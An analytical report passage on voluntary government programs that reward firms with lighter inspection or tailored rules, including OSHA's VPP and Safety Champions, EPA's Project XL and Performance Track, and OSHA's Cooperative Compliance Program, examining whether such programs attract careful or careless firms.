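OSHA's rules allowed much of this. The agency took no action until a site's injury rate over three years, or four for some small sites, exceeded the industry average. The site then had two more years to bring its rate down, so it could report more injuries than its industry for up to six years and stay exempt from routine inspections. OSHA did not always enforce even these lenient rules. Of the 108 sites with high three-year rates, 28 had no documented action or had missed a required rate-reduction plan. The auditors also found 127 sites at least six months overdue for a review, a count that reflects corrections from OSHA.

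OSHA accepted the auditors' recommendations but disputed the 13 percent figure, saying the vast majority of members had exemplary systems. It argued that injury rates fluctuate, especially at small firms, and are only one of many things it considers. It also cited a May 2013 policy of marking a member inactive within ten days when a death or catastrophe triggers an inspection.

OSHA is right that a high injury rate doesn't prove that a site is careless. In an industry averaging three injuries per 100 workers, a 50-worker site that is half as dangerous as the average would still exceed the average rate over three years about 8 percent of the time, or less often if it could discard its worst year. The 108 sites with high three-year rates made up 6 percent of members, so luck could explain many of them. Luck is a much weaker explanation for 79 sites with serious, willful or repeat violations.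 An agency that wants to allow for luck needs to visit high-rate sites promptly rather than wait several years for their rates to improve.

### Are members really twice as safe?

OSHA has continued to defend VPP by pointing to its members' low injury rates. In 2012, it testified to Congress that these rates were 52 percent below their industries' averages. OSHA's *Annual Evaluation of Calendar Year 2019 Injury and Illness Rates* gives 51 percent for sites outside construction, and the 2021 evaluation gives 53 percent. Both evaluations rely on members' own annual reports.

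The injury and illness rates that sites reported have often differed from those OSHA's reviewers found. GAO compared the two for a sample of 184 sites but had no data for 43 percent of them. Among the rest, 35 percent had reported a different rate from the one in OSHA's review. One site had reported a rate of zero when the true rate was 1.7. The reviewers' figures may also have been wrong, because in almost 80 percent of cases OSHA's regional office had not obtained the approval it needed to see workers' medical records.

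The Office of Inspector General found even larger discrepancies between OSHA's national figures and its reviews. At 38 of 63 sites, the rates differed by at least half. The auditors did not consider the sample representative, and they didn't report whether the national figures tended to be too high or too low. OSHA's records were also too poor to establish how many members the programs had. The agency kept these records in at least 11 separate databases, which gave totals from 1,743 to 1,859.

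Even accurate rates wouldn't show that VPP works, because OSHA admits sites partly for having low rates. A hundred-worker site that is exactly average but passes the test in the earlier example by luck will typically have a record 29 percent below the industry average for the three qualifying years. Small groups of sites can produce odder results. In 2019 the six Merit sites, which by definition had something to improve, reported rates 86 percent below their industries' averages, while Star sites reported rates 51 percent below.

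In 2004, GAO recommended a proper evaluation of VPP, and OSHA hired Gallup, which surveyed all 834 federal members and reported in 2005. Only 46 percent responded, and 34 percent completed the questionnaire. Gallup didn't check the injury rates that members reported or account for other factors that might have affected them. Two-thirds of its report concerned members' efforts to mentor and recruit other employers. GAO concluded that nobody could use the report to show that the program was effective.

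OSHA told GAO that it had no plans for another study, and no controlled study of VPP's effect on injuries appears to have come out since. Researchers could have made a fairer comparison using OSHA's backlog of applications, which in one region waited an average of 687 days before processing began. Those applicants had already volunteered and believed they qualified, so researchers could have compared them with similar sites that OSHA had reached sooner. But OSHA would have needed a reliable list of applicants, and only 19 names appeared in both its national and regional records.

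The evidence is consistent with a large selection effect and almost no program effect, but also with real improvement at sites that worked hard to qualify. Some workers told GAO that VPP had led managers to fix hazards the workers had complained about for years. Such improvement could come well before admission, so even a study that followed sites from the day they joined might miss it.

### What the exemption costs

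Exempting a site from inspections puts its workers at greater risk only if inspections prevent injuries. That effect is hard to measure because agencies usually inspect sites after something has gone wrong, when injuries would often have fallen anyway. Levine, Toffel and Johnson's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) avoided this problem by studying high-hazard industries in which California's workplace safety agency assigned inspections at random. It matched 409 inspected workplaces with 409 that were eligible but not chosen. Inspections reduced injury claims by 9.4 percent and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. There was no sign that inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

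OSHA estimated that VPP members outside construction avoided 4,035 recordable injuries in 2021, when their injury rates were 53 percent below their industries' averages. That implies they had about 3,600 injuries, compared with about 7,600 at average rates. If inspections reduced injuries by the same percentage at these sites as in California, a rough calculation suggests that inspecting all of them would prevent about 340 injuries a year. Inspecting the same number of average sites with equally large workforces would prevent about 715. Exempting members is therefore worthwhile if their reported rates are right and OSHA sends the inspectors to more dangerous sites instead.

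It is not clear that VPP frees many OSHA inspectors to work elsewhere. Reviews take a lot of staff time, and GAO warned that expanding VPP would leave fewer resources for enforcing the rules at other workplaces. OSHA is also supposed to review Star sites far more often than it inspects the average workplace. Outside the program, members in hazardous industries would face more routine inspections than most workplaces, but many members probably still see OSHA more often than they would if they left. For them, the main benefit is that reviewers don't issue fines. Nobody has tested whether these cooperative reviews prevent as many injuries as inspections do, which is perhaps the most important gap in the evidence on VPP.

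### A discount that attracted dangerous firms

Pennsylvania offered a different reward from OSHA's and attracted different firms. Since 1994, it has given firms a 5 percent discount on workers' compensation insurance premiums if they have a certified safety committee of managers and workers. *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program* (Liu, Burns and colleagues, 2010) found that firms were more likely to join and less likely to drop out if they had higher injury rates, were larger, or were in high-risk industries.

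The discount probably explains much of this. Firms with many injuries tend to pay more for insurance, so a percentage discount is worth more to them. A 5% discount saves a firm $1,000 on a $20,000 premium and $10,000 on a $200,000 premium. Unlike VPP, the program had no injury-rate test to keep out more dangerous firms.

The certificate would have misled an insurer or customer who took it as a sign of a safe firm. But a state that wants to reduce injuries may want to attract dangerous firms, since they have more injuries to prevent. OSHA followed the same reasoning in its Maine 200 program, which sought out employers with many injuries.

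Liu and colleagues then compared participants with similar firms outside the program and found that participants' injury rates had fallen no faster. Participants had the most room to improve, but many took the discount without meeting its conditions, such as training their committee members, and Pennsylvania didn't make sure that they met them. Injuries fell more at participants that complied well than at those that complied poorly. Safety committees may therefore work when firms take them seriously, though firms that bother to train their committees may be more careful in other ways too.

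### OSHA's 2026 changes

OSHA's new VPP manual took effect on June 16, 2026. It divides a site's safety system into seven elements, replacing the four in a January 2020 directive, according to Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems*. The manual separates worker participation from management leadership and adds headings for evaluating the safety program and coordinating with contractors and staffing agencies. The association of VPP members supports the changes, as Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary Protection Programs* (2026) reported.

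Two new honors for long-standing members may affect oversight more. One of them, VPP Elite, is for sites with at least 15 consecutive years in the program. OSHA will review these sites only every seven or eight years. To qualify, a site must have had injury rates below its industry's average in each of the last five years, with no work-related deaths and no serious citations. It must also support at least one volunteer reviewer and answer extra questions in its annual report. A site that stops meeting the conditions returns to the ordinary Star review schedule.

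Basing lighter oversight on a long record makes more sense than granting it to anyone who applies. But a site can change quickly under a new owner or manager. If its safety effort lapses at a random point between reviews, the next review is on average about two years away on a four-year schedule and almost four years away on Elite's. Until then, OSHA would have to rely on accidents, complaints and the site's own reports to learn of the lapse.

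Under VPP Emeritus, by contrast, a site with at least 25 consecutive years as a Star member can leave the program but returns to the routine inspection lists. It receives a letter of commendation and the right to buy a brass plate, and it no longer has to host reviews or write annual reports, but it must take down its VPP flag. This is a promising way to screen firms, because a site with something to hide has more reason to keep its exemption from routine inspections. But leaving also means giving up a valuable label, so some very careful members will probably decline. OSHA plans to review participation in Emeritus every year and to evaluate Elite after five years. It says it will consider ending Elite if too few sites accept or qualify for it, but it has set no similar test based on injuries.

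OSHA also started a program, Safety Champions, for employers that are far below VPP's standards. Bloomberg Law's *Workplace Safety Agency Unveils New Voluntary Compliance Program* (2026) reported its announcement on March 16. Under OSHA's *Safety Champions Program Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), participants build a safety program in three steps. They assess their hazards and draft policies, put the policies into practice, and then routinely check and improve them. A worksite with past violations can join once OSHA has closed any open enforcement case. Safety Champions replaces OSHA Challenge, and participants that complete the new program can apply for VPP.

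Safety Champions offers no relief from inspections. Participants receive letters of recognition, and those at the advanced step may use the program's logo and appear on OSHA's website when they finish. Careless firms therefore have little reason to join for protection from enforcement. Other firms may also have little reason to join beyond free advice from the volunteers who also serve VPP. *OSHA Debuts Safety Champions Program for Employers* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2026) advises employers to weigh participation against enforcement risks. One risk, presumably, is that a firm will document hazards and then fail to fix them.

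The volunteers also decide when a participant has completed a step, typically without visiting the worksite. Faking compliance would therefore be much easier than in VPP, and a customer who sees the logo on a firm's letterhead may not know the difference between the two programs. In the summer, Kopf (2026) wrote in *OSHA's New Safety Champions Program* that it was too early to tell how many employers would join or what effect the program would have. OSHA plans to judge the program by the number of participants and volunteers, the steps completed, the volunteers' activities and participants' own accounts of their progress, but it does not plan to track participants' injury rates.

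## EPA's Project XL

Project XL changed the rules its participants had to follow, whereas VPP spares its members some inspections but leaves the rules the same. The Clinton administration announced the program, short for "eXcellence and Leadership", in March 1995, soon after Republicans won control of Congress on a promise to shrink government. EPA would excuse a site from specific environmental rules if its owner made enforceable commitments to better results than full compliance would bring. For example, a factory might be allowed to change its equipment without waiting for a new air permit if it kept its total pollution below a fixed limit.

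EPA judged proposals by eight criteria, according to Wiessner's *Regulatory Innovation* (2002), an account by a former lawyer for a Minnesota environmental group that took part in three XL negotiations. A proposal had to offer better environmental results, save money and paperwork, and have the support of people with a stake in the site. EPA also looked for innovation that prevents pollution instead of treating it, lessons that other sites could use, feasibility, and a plan for monitoring and reporting. A project also couldn't shift risks onto other people, for instance by moving toxic fumes from a chimney to the shop floor.

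EPA wanted 50 projects within two years and expected each negotiation to take six months. By April 1997, almost two years later, it had approved three. In a 1999 progress report, EPA listed 14 signed agreements, one of which had already ended, and 31 other proposals in development. *Project XL* (Lund 2000), written by the program's manager, counts about 50 projects by including those that EPA was still negotiating.

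EPA's *Regulatory Reinvention (XL) Pilot Projects* (1997), a notice that revised the program's terms, describes XL as intended for "good actors". EPA generally turned away a site facing enforcement action until its owner had settled the case. But the agency invited average performers as well as leaders. XL's purpose was to test ideas that could later become rules for everyone, and Lund writes that EPA didn't see it as a separate track for well-behaved firms. A program for testing ideas doesn't need to sort firms perfectly, but EPA still had to decide which firms to trust with exemptions.

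### Better than what?

A firm can promise to do better than full compliance only if it and the agency agree on what would happen otherwise. EPA at first did not define this baseline, because it wanted to encourage creative proposals. The law professor Rena Steinzor pointed out in *Regulatory Reinvention and Project XL* (1996) that companies could therefore measure improvement against what they actually emitted, what their permits allowed, or what they expected to emit after expanding. An old permit may be far too generous, and a planned expansion may never happen.

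The choice of baseline also affects which firms find it easy to join. Suppose two factories each have a permit to emit 1,000 tons of pollution a year. The careful one has voluntarily cut its emissions to 400 tons, while the careless one emits 900, and EPA asks each to improve on the baseline by 10 percent.

| Baseline | Careful factory's new limit (tons) | Careless factory's new limit (tons) |
|---|---|---|
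| Permitted emissions | 900 | 900 |
| Actual emissions | 360 | 810 |
| EPA's 1997 baseline, if a coming rule will allow only 500 tons | 360 | 450 |

If the baseline is permitted emissions, the careful factory could qualify while more than doubling its pollution. If the baseline is actual emissions, both factories get cleaner, but the careful one has probably made its cheapest cuts already, so cutting its next 40 tons may cost more than cutting the careless factory's 90. Joining would then cost the careful firm more, whereas separation requires that it cost the careful firm less.

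The 1997 notice set the baseline at a site's actual emissions or the emissions that future rules would allow, whichever was lower. This reduces the careful factory's disadvantage when tougher rules are coming, because a careless factory can no longer take credit for cuts it would soon have to make anyway.

In most cases, though, EPA counted a company's earlier voluntary cuts as part of the baseline, so the company got no credit for them. The agency argued that credits would let a company bank its past cuts and draw on them to pollute more later. It promised to consider past leadership when deciding whether a project that met the baseline was good enough to approve. But it acknowledged that firms that had done little so far should be able to make far greater improvements.

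### Missing legal authority

An idea that the rules already allowed hardly needed Project XL. Steinzor quotes a motto of EPA's staff: "If it isn't illegal, it isn't XL." But Congress had passed no law authorizing the program. EPA could change its own regulations, but it couldn't waive the statutes behind them.

EPA first considered not enforcing the rules it had agreed to waive. But US environmental laws let private citizens sue polluters, and EPA's promise didn't bind those citizens. A company could have kept every term of its agreement and still lost in court for breaking the original rule. EPA therefore began writing the terms into permits, variances or special regulations that applied to a single site. Citizens could still challenge EPA's decision, Lund explains, but a company that kept to its new terms was safe.

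Companies wanted Congress to protect them by law, but by early 2000 Congress had not seriously considered a bill. EPA maintained in 1997 that statutory limits had generally not been a real barrier to good projects. That may be true of the proposals it received, but companies could foresee the problem, and some may not have submitted their bolder ideas.

### Intel's cap in Arizona

Intel signed one of the first agreements in November 1996, for its semiconductor plant in Chandler, Arizona. Chipmakers often change their equipment and processes, and each significant change could require a new air permit. Intel accepted limits on the whole plant's emissions, low enough to keep the plant a "minor source" of air pollution, which faces lighter requirements than a major one. As long as Intel stayed within those limits, it could change its processes and put up new buildings without further air permit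 reviews. Intel also combined its reports to regulators and published its environmental results online.

EPA's *Encouraging Innovation, Delivering Results* (2000) reports that Intel had stayed well under every limit. The company avoided 30 to 50 permit reviews a year, saving millions of dollars in production delays, and decided to build a $2 billion factory at the site under the existing cap.

Staying well under the emissions cap is a good result if the cap was tight, but it could also mean that the cap was loose. Intel had room under it for a $2 billion factory, which suggests either that the company had a lot of slack from the start or that its engineers had become very good at reducing emissions.

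Steinzor had already raised several objections to such caps. If a cap covers a whole class of pollutants, a company can emit more of the most toxic ones and less of the others without exceeding it. A cap that leaves room for future construction permits extra pollution even if the company never builds. And a company with a cap avoids costs that its competitors still bear.

Merck's agreement for a drug factory in Elkton, Virginia, signed in December 1997, met some of these objections. It required total pollution to fall by capping emissions at least 20 percent below the plant's 1992 and 1993 levels. Within that total, Merck agreed to cut sulfur dioxide by 25 percent and nitrogen oxides by 10 percent, to reduce acid rain and protect visibility in nearby Shenandoah National Park. It did so by converting its coal-fired powerhouse to natural gas, a $10 million investment that no regulation required.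 It also had to keep more detailed records as its emissions approached the cap. The conversion is easy to check and hard to fake, but it shows only that Merck could afford cleaner fuel, not that it ran the plant carefully.

### 3M's failed negotiation in Minnesota

The manufacturer 3M was among the first eight participants that President Clinton announced in November 1995. For its adhesives plant in Hutchinson, Minnesota, it wanted a cap on air emissions along with relief from rules on hazardous waste, stormwater and emergency reports. In return it offered to keep toxic emissions within the state's health guidelines, publish its results online and accept third-party audits.

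Steinzor found worrying gaps in the draft permit. 3M would not have had to report an accidental release of toxic air pollutants, however large, as long as the year's total stayed under the cap. The company's emergency procedures only had to be "similar" to the state's, and the permit didn't define "similar".

The talks broke down largely over the baseline. 3M already emitted less than its permit allowed, partly because of controls it had installed voluntarily, and it wanted credit for them. It also wanted room for emissions to rise, because it didn't know which products the plant would make in the future. National environmental groups objected that higher pollution was not superior performance.

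EPA and 3M worked out a test that gave the company some credit and allowed for some growth, but it was so complex that they would have struggled to explain it to the public. 3M then balked at making the test enforceable because it feared that EPA could find it in violation even when its emissions were far below what the ordinary rules allowed. The company also needed a permit soon to get its products to market, and it withdrew.

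This doesn't necessarily mean that 3M was less careful than it claimed. A careful firm should find it easy to guarantee good results, but much of 3M's risk came from not knowing what products it would develop, which would make any firm wary of a binding promise. Even after months of negotiation, well-informed people disagreed about what kind of firm 3M was. Some local environmentalists thought it was gaming the system, while Wiessner's group, which had taken part in the talks, thought the permit was worth the risk.

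The failure discouraged other companies, and Wiessner writes that only two other corporate proposals in Minnesota remained afterward. EPA kept one of 3M's ideas. According to EPA's *Innovations in Core Functions*, a 1999 rule change let makers of magnetic tape control some tanks and mixing equipment less strictly if they controlled their coating lines better.

### What it cost to join

Blackman and Mazurek (1999), in *The Cost of Developing Site-Specific Environmental Regulations*, surveyed companies and EPA offices involved in 11 projects. Krupnick, Boyd and colleagues, in *The Economics of Tailored Regulation and the Implications for Project XL*, put the average cost of reaching an agreement at $350,000 for the company and $110,000 for EPA's regional office. Blackman and Mazurek's own paper gives more than $450,000 per firm, which is apparently the combined figure. These figures exclude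 the cost of new pollution equipment.

About half of the cost came from dealing with EPA's regional offices and getting final approval from headquarters. Negotiations with residents and other interested parties accounted for only about a fifth, though many critics had expected them to be the main burden. Companies and EPA staff most often blamed the unclear meaning of "superior performance" and poor coordination among EPA's offices.

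The study also compared 23 characteristics of the sites and their proposals to find out why some agreements cost more than others. With so few projects, a few characteristics would probably match the costs by chance, but there was one clear pattern. Every expensive project either covered several sites or replaced air permit reviews with a cap, while none of the cheap ones asked for such a cap and only one covered several sites. The most innovative proposals therefore tended to cost the most, although they were the ones EPA most wanted to test.

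If the cost of joining depends on the proposal and not on the firm, it can't separate careful firms from careless ones, but it can separate large firms from small ones, because large firms have more to gain. Weyerhaeuser's pulp mill in Georgia reported saving $376,000 in its first year, so at the average cost its agreement would have paid for itself in about 11 months. A mill that saved a tenth as much would have needed more than nine years. *Tailored Regulation* (Blackman and Boyd, 1999) reports that six of the first eight firms to carry out XL projects were among the top three in their industries by market share.

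Joining also took a long time. U.S. Filter, a waste recycler, dropped one of its two proposed projects because the main customer bought its own equipment rather than wait. The window maker Andersen ended up seeking relief from only two federal rules, and Wiessner expected its permit to take more than four years. EPA later sped up the process, and the developers of an old steel site in Atlanta went from first talks to a signed agreement in eight months.

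Large and patient firms may be more careful than average, and EPA's check of enforcement records would have kept out some bad applicants. But a rich, careless firm with a clean record could have afforded to enter as easily as a careful one. Long negotiations might have taught EPA something about the applicants, but Wiessner found that Andersen and others hesitated to be fully candid because they feared regulators would use the information against them.

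### How a special deal can do harm

Project XL could also hurt firms that stayed outside it. Blackman and Boyd model "tailored regulation", in which a firm pays a fixed cost to negotiate its own terms and can then produce more cheaply. If the firm has no competitors, it makes more profit, customers get more of the product, and the environment improves because the regulator insists on it. But if two firms compete, society as a whole can lose.

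In the example, an efficient firm can make each unit for 30, while an inefficient one needs 60. The market price is 100 minus the total number of units sold. The inefficient firm then spends 50 negotiating an agreement that lowers its cost per unit to 53. Customers' gain in the table is the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they do pay.

| | Before the agreement | After the agreement |
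|---|---|---|
| Efficient firm's output | 33.3 | 31 |
| Inefficient firm's output | 3.3 | 8 |
| Efficient firm's profit | 1,111 | 961 |
| Inefficient firm's profit | 11 | 14 |
| Customers' gain | 672 | 761 |
| Total welfare | 1,794 | 1,736 |

The efficient firm loses more than its rival and the customers together gain. Negotiation accounts for 50 of the total loss of 58. The other 8 arises because the inefficient firm takes over production that the efficient firm could do for little more than half the cost.

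The example assumes that the environmental benefit is negligible, so a deal that greatly reduced pollution could still be worthwhile. The result also depends on which firm gets the deal. If the efficient firm had cut its cost from 30 to 23 on the same terms, total welfare would have risen to about 2,156. But the other firm's output would have fallen from 3.3 to 1, and a real company in that position might close.

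XL mostly attracted market leaders, which are probably efficient, so EPA may have avoided the case in the table. But EPA also wanted to spread successful ideas across whole industries, which would help inefficient firms too and give firms less reason to join. Suppose two firms each start with a cost of 40 per unit, and one spends 100 on an agreement that lowers its cost to 33. If only that firm gets the agreement's terms, its profit rises by 108. If its rival gets the same terms for free, the first firm's profit falls by 1, so it would do better not to negotiate.

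It isn't clear that XL harmed participants' competitors in practice. Krupnick and colleagues looked for evidence but made little progress, partly because fewer than 20 projects were under way.

### What EPA gained from the experiment

EPA's own evaluations were encouraging. Lund reports that every sponsor whose project had been operating for more than a year was meeting or exceeding its commitments. Three companies, Intel, Weyerhaeuser and the chemical maker Witco, had together eliminated 20,853 tons of common air pollutants such as sulfur dioxide and reused more than a billion gallons of water. Residents near some sites told EPA that they had gained information and influence.

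EPA calculated the pollution reductions by subtracting actual emissions from each project's agreed baseline, so a generous baseline would make the reduction look larger. The figures also don't separate the effect of XL from what the companies would have done without it. EPA attributes some of the expected improvement at Weyerhaeuser's mill to a modernization program, and the company might have modernized anyway.

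The stronger case for XL is that it improved rules for other firms. EPA used the Weyerhaeuser project to develop new options in its national rule for pulp and paper mills. After negotiating Merck's permit, it gave drug makers across the industry some advance approval for production changes. Because of a project in Boston, it let contractors nationwide send lead paint debris from homes to municipal landfills, which made removing the lead cheaper. None of these benefits depended on whether XL attracted careful firms.

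Lund faulted EPA for announcing the program with little outside advice and then making policy in a hurry as disputes arose. The first projects were in trouble before the agency was ready to discuss how the program would work. She advised discussing baselines early and involving both local and national critics from the start. She also suggested turning the concessions that had worked into a standard list of rewards for good performers, so that firms would not have to negotiate individually. EPA soon tried something similar in Performance Track, a program for sites with good environmental records.

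## Lighter supervision for firms with good records

Under Project XL, EPA had to negotiate each site's rules separately. A regulator can avoid most of that work with tiered supervision, in which it keeps the rules the same but inspects firms more or less often according to their record or status. If inspectors' findings decide which firms get fewer inspections, a careless firm can't qualify just by applying. The prospect of fewer inspections can also make a small fine more effective.

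### How a small fine can deter

Many firms obey rules that they could profitably break, given how rare inspections are and how low the law often caps fines. The economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). In his model, a regulator inspects one group of firms rarely and fines them lightly, and inspects another group often and fines them heavily. A firm caught violating in the first group moves to the other. To return, it must pass an inspection, and even then the regulator may keep it in the heavily inspected group.

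Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model with these numbers:

| | Lightly inspected group | Heavily inspected group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection each period | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Average fine per period for a constant violator | 10 | 150 |
| Effect of an inspection | Violators move to the other group | Compliant firms have a 90% chance of moving to the other group |

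Suppose that compliance costs a firm 200 per period. That is more than the average fine in either group, so a firm that considered only the current period would never comply. Now suppose the firm looks ahead, counting each period's costs at 90 percent of the previous period's. If it starts in the heavily inspected group and always violates, its fines will total 1,500. If it complies whenever it is in that group and violates whenever it is in the lightly inspected one, its total cost is only about 877. The firm will pay 200 to avoid an average fine of 150 because complying also gives it a chance of moving to the lightly inspected group. Economists call this added incentive leverage.

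Leverage depends on firms having a realistic chance of returning to lighter supervision. If a compliant firm had only a 10 percent chance of returning after an inspection, the same strategy would cost it about 1,737, and it would do better to violate permanently.

With the original numbers, the firm spends about 31 percent of its time in the heavily inspected group and complies only then. The regulator achieves this while inspecting the firm in only 29 percent of periods on average. If it inspected at random at the same rate and always charged the higher fine, the average fine would be 88 and the firm would never comply.

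In the model, a firm's status is only a rough guide to whether it complies. Firms that can comply for less than 10 always do so, and stay in the lightly inspected group once they reach it. Firms with costs above about 352 never comply, and end up permanently in the heavily inspected group. Firms with costs in between comply only under heavy inspection. If half of all firms could comply for less than 10 and the other half for 200, about 41 percent of the lightly inspected group would be violating the rules at any given time. A regulator that stopped inspecting this group would lose its means of finding the violators.

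People respond less sharply than the model predicts. Cason and Gangadharan had 114 students decide whether to comply and paid them according to their results. With a compliance cost of 200 and a good chance of escaping the heavily inspected group, the students should always have violated in the lightly inspected group and always complied in the other. They complied 11 percent of the time in the lightly inspected group and 63 percent in the heavily inspected one. There is less evidence from real firms, because nobody knows whether uninspected firms are complying. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, which regulators inspected more often for three to six months after catching them in a violation. A study of Canadian petroleum storage sites found that inspections deterred later violations, but only slightly.

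Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, found that a regulator could manage with fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme requires by moving firms into the heavily inspected group at random and releasing them only after they pass an inspection. However, a good record would then no longer protect a firm from heavy inspection. *Regulatory Dealing* suggests that an agency may tolerate a firm's violations in some places to get better compliance in others, which could also explain why firms comply when expected fines are low.

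### EPA's Performance Track

EPA's Performance Track, which ran from 2000 to 2009, gave lighter supervision to sites that the agency considered environmental leaders. EPA modeled the program on VPP. Members became a low priority for routine federal inspections, could store hazardous waste for longer and file some air pollution reports less often. EPA also publicized their membership and let them fly a flag.

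*Performance Track's Postmortem* (Coglianese and Nash, 2014) describes the program's four entry requirements. A site needed an environmental management system, a set of procedures for tracking and reducing its effects on the environment. It also needed a good compliance record, with no environmental crimes in the previous five years and no significant civil violations in the previous three. It had to show past improvements and commit to further ones that the law didn't require, usually four over three years. Finally, it had to keep its neighbors informed and respond to their concerns.

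EPA checked its enforcement databases and reviewed each site's 29-page application, but it didn't visit sites before admitting them. It accepted 75 percent of applications, often after helping applicants correct them. Until 2004, a site could audit its own management system. When EPA visited 24 members in 2003, it found that 15 had substandard systems, though their paperwork had seldom revealed a problem. EPA then required an independent audit, and such problems became less common. EPA visited fewer than a third of members over the program's life.

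The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (2007) examined a random sample of 40 members. Of the 30 that had completed a three-year cycle, only two met all their commitments, and the others most commonly met half. EPA replied that it had encouraged members to set "stretch" goals they might not reach. Members in the sample improved by an average of 16 percent on the measures they chose, although five of the 40 got worse.

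Under EPA's rules, a member couldn't lose its place just for missing its goals. This protected careful firms that missed ambitious goals, but it also let careless firms promise as much as careful ones at little risk. Members also reported only on the areas they had chosen, so EPA couldn't tell whether a site that used less water was polluting more in some other way.

The auditors also compared members with other sites in their industries. Of 27 members that reported toxic releases, 22 released less than their industry's average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a few very dirty plants can raise an average enough that most plants fall below it. Of 35 members that inspectors had visited, 22 did better than their industry on every measure of compliance and 13 did worse on at least one. Regulators had not inspected the other five members, including two chemical plants, in the previous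 five years.

In Harrington's model, a firm caught violating the rules loses its place in the lightly inspected group. By contrast, as of August 2006, EPA had not asked any Performance Track member to leave because of violations, although one had faced 20 formal enforcement actions in five years. It had expelled 20 members for failing to submit reports and 25 for inadequate management systems.

Members also had little to lose. States carry out most environmental inspections, and by September 2006 only 15 had agreed to make members a low priority for inspection. One reason was that EPA judged state agencies partly by how many inspections they did. The EPA Office of Inspector General found that federal inspections of members had declined but state inspections largely had not. EPA estimated in 2004 that its special treatment would save the average member only about $1,350 a year.

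### What distinguished Performance Track's members

In one part of their study of who joined Performance Track, Coglianese and Nash compared five members with five sites that had never applied, matched by industry, size, location and compliance history. They found no significant differences in environmental performance or in commitment to managing it responsibly. Five pairs are too few to rule out a modest difference, and because the sites were matched on compliance history, the comparison could not reveal a difference in compliance history. The members were, however, more eager to deal with outsiders and win recognition from government.

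Coglianese and Nash then surveyed several thousand sites and received 678 responses, from about a third of the applicants they reached and a fifth of the other sites. Applicants sought the views of community and environmental groups more often than non-applicants did, and cared more about government recognition. Seventy-five percent of applicants belonged to another voluntary program, compared with 31 percent of non-applicants. Coglianese and Nash call sites like the applicants "extroverts".

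The survey is somewhat reassuring about adverse selection. Applicants valued exemption from inspections no more than other sites did, and they worried less that joining would bring closer government scrutiny. We would expect the opposite if the program had mainly attracted firms with something to hide. But firms that are comfortable with regulators aren't necessarily clean, and applicants' higher ratings of their own environmental performance are weak evidence that they are.

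EPA's screening seemed to favor cleaner applicants. In two of three statistical comparisons, the applicants it admitted released about three million fewer pounds of toxic chemicals than the other applicants. But EPA never compared members with sites that had not applied, so it had no basis for calling its members top performers. Another analysis ranked 129 members by the estimated health risk from their releases, and 64 percent fell in the riskier half of all reporting sites. That ranking didn't adjust for size, so a large, well-run plant could easily have ranked badly.

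EPA commissioned a separate evaluation from the research organization RAND. In *An Assessment of the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency's National Environmental Performance Track*, Hassell, Clancy and colleagues (2010) examined how EPA designed and ran the program, and they warned readers not to treat the study as a measure of the program's environmental impact. They advised EPA to make the design of such programs clearer and to find new ways to validate environmental performance independently.

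Performance Track was also too small to free many inspectors for other work. In 2006 it had the equivalent of about 28 full-time staff for 417 members, or one for every 15. It had 547 members when it closed, while about 700,000 American sites needed environmental permits. Lisa Jackson called it "window-dressing" shortly before she was nominated to head EPA, and she ended it within months of taking office in 2009.

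### Maine 200 and the Cooperative Compliance Program

OSHA used the threat of inspection much more forcefully in Maine 200, a program that offered the Maine employers with the most workers' compensation claims a choice between working with OSHA to fix hazards and facing certain inspection. OSHA considered this and similar pilots in New Hampshire and Wisconsin successful, and extended the approach to other states. But claims at employers chosen for having an unusually large number would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. Counting claims also singled out large employers, even those whose workers were no more likely to get hurt.

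OSHA (1997) tried to correct the bias against large employers when it expanded the approach nationally as the Cooperative Compliance Program. It collected injury records from about 80,000 worksites and selected those that reported at least seven injuries or illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers serious enough to cause lost workdays or restricted duties. OSHA excluded the most dangerous sites from the program and planned to inspect them all. It gave the others a choice:

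| Employer's choice | Chance of a targeted inspection by the end of 1999 |
|---|---|
| Stay out | 100% |
| Join | At most 30% |
| Join and use a state safety consultant (small employers only) | At most 10% |

Employers that joined had to correct hazards, involve workers and run a full safety and health program. If they didn't, OSHA could put them back on the list of employers it was certain to inspect.

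The most dangerous sites had the most to gain from avoiding an inspection, so this offer would have done little to separate careful firms from careless ones. That is acceptable if the aim is to make dangerous workplaces safer, but OSHA still had to find out which employers were keeping their word. A 30 percent chance of inspection is far higher than most American workplaces face, but a firm that wrote a safety program and ignored it would still have a good chance of avoiding inspection.

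OSHA built the list from employers' own injury logs, so a firm that hid injuries could avoid the choice. OSHA planned to check the records of 250 randomly chosen worksites. It set no target for reducing injuries, because reported injuries may rise at first when a better safety program encourages workers to speak up.

Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce sued, and the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck the program down in April 1999 in *Chamber of Commerce v. United States Department of Labor*. OSHA argued that it didn't need to consult the public first because joining was voluntary. The court rejected this, calling the program's voluntary form "but a veil for the threat it obscures" and reasoning that an inspection can burden an employer as much as a fine. The program also asked for more than the law did, including compliance with voluntary industry standards, so an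 employer that didn't want an inspection had to meet new safety standards.

The ruling didn't forbid OSHA from inspecting dangerous workplaces more often, or even from reviving the program after seeking public comment. The D.C. Circuit suggested that OSHA would have had a better case if the program had merely let employers inspect themselves for violations of existing law. The one dissenting judge agreed that OSHA should have sought comment, but thought the case belonged in a lower court. Under this ruling, an agency takes a legal risk when it makes the alternative to a voluntary program so unpleasant that few firms would refuse to join, but a weaker threat gives careless firms less reason to change.

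### The FDA's attempt to approve developers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to use the overall quality of a firm to decide how closely to review its new products. The agency normally reviews medical devices individually, including software that helps diagnose or treat disease. This is awkward for software, which developers may want to update every few weeks. In 2017, the FDA began a pilot of "precertification", in which it would assess the developer first. Developers that did well could sell some lower-risk software after a shorter review, or without one.

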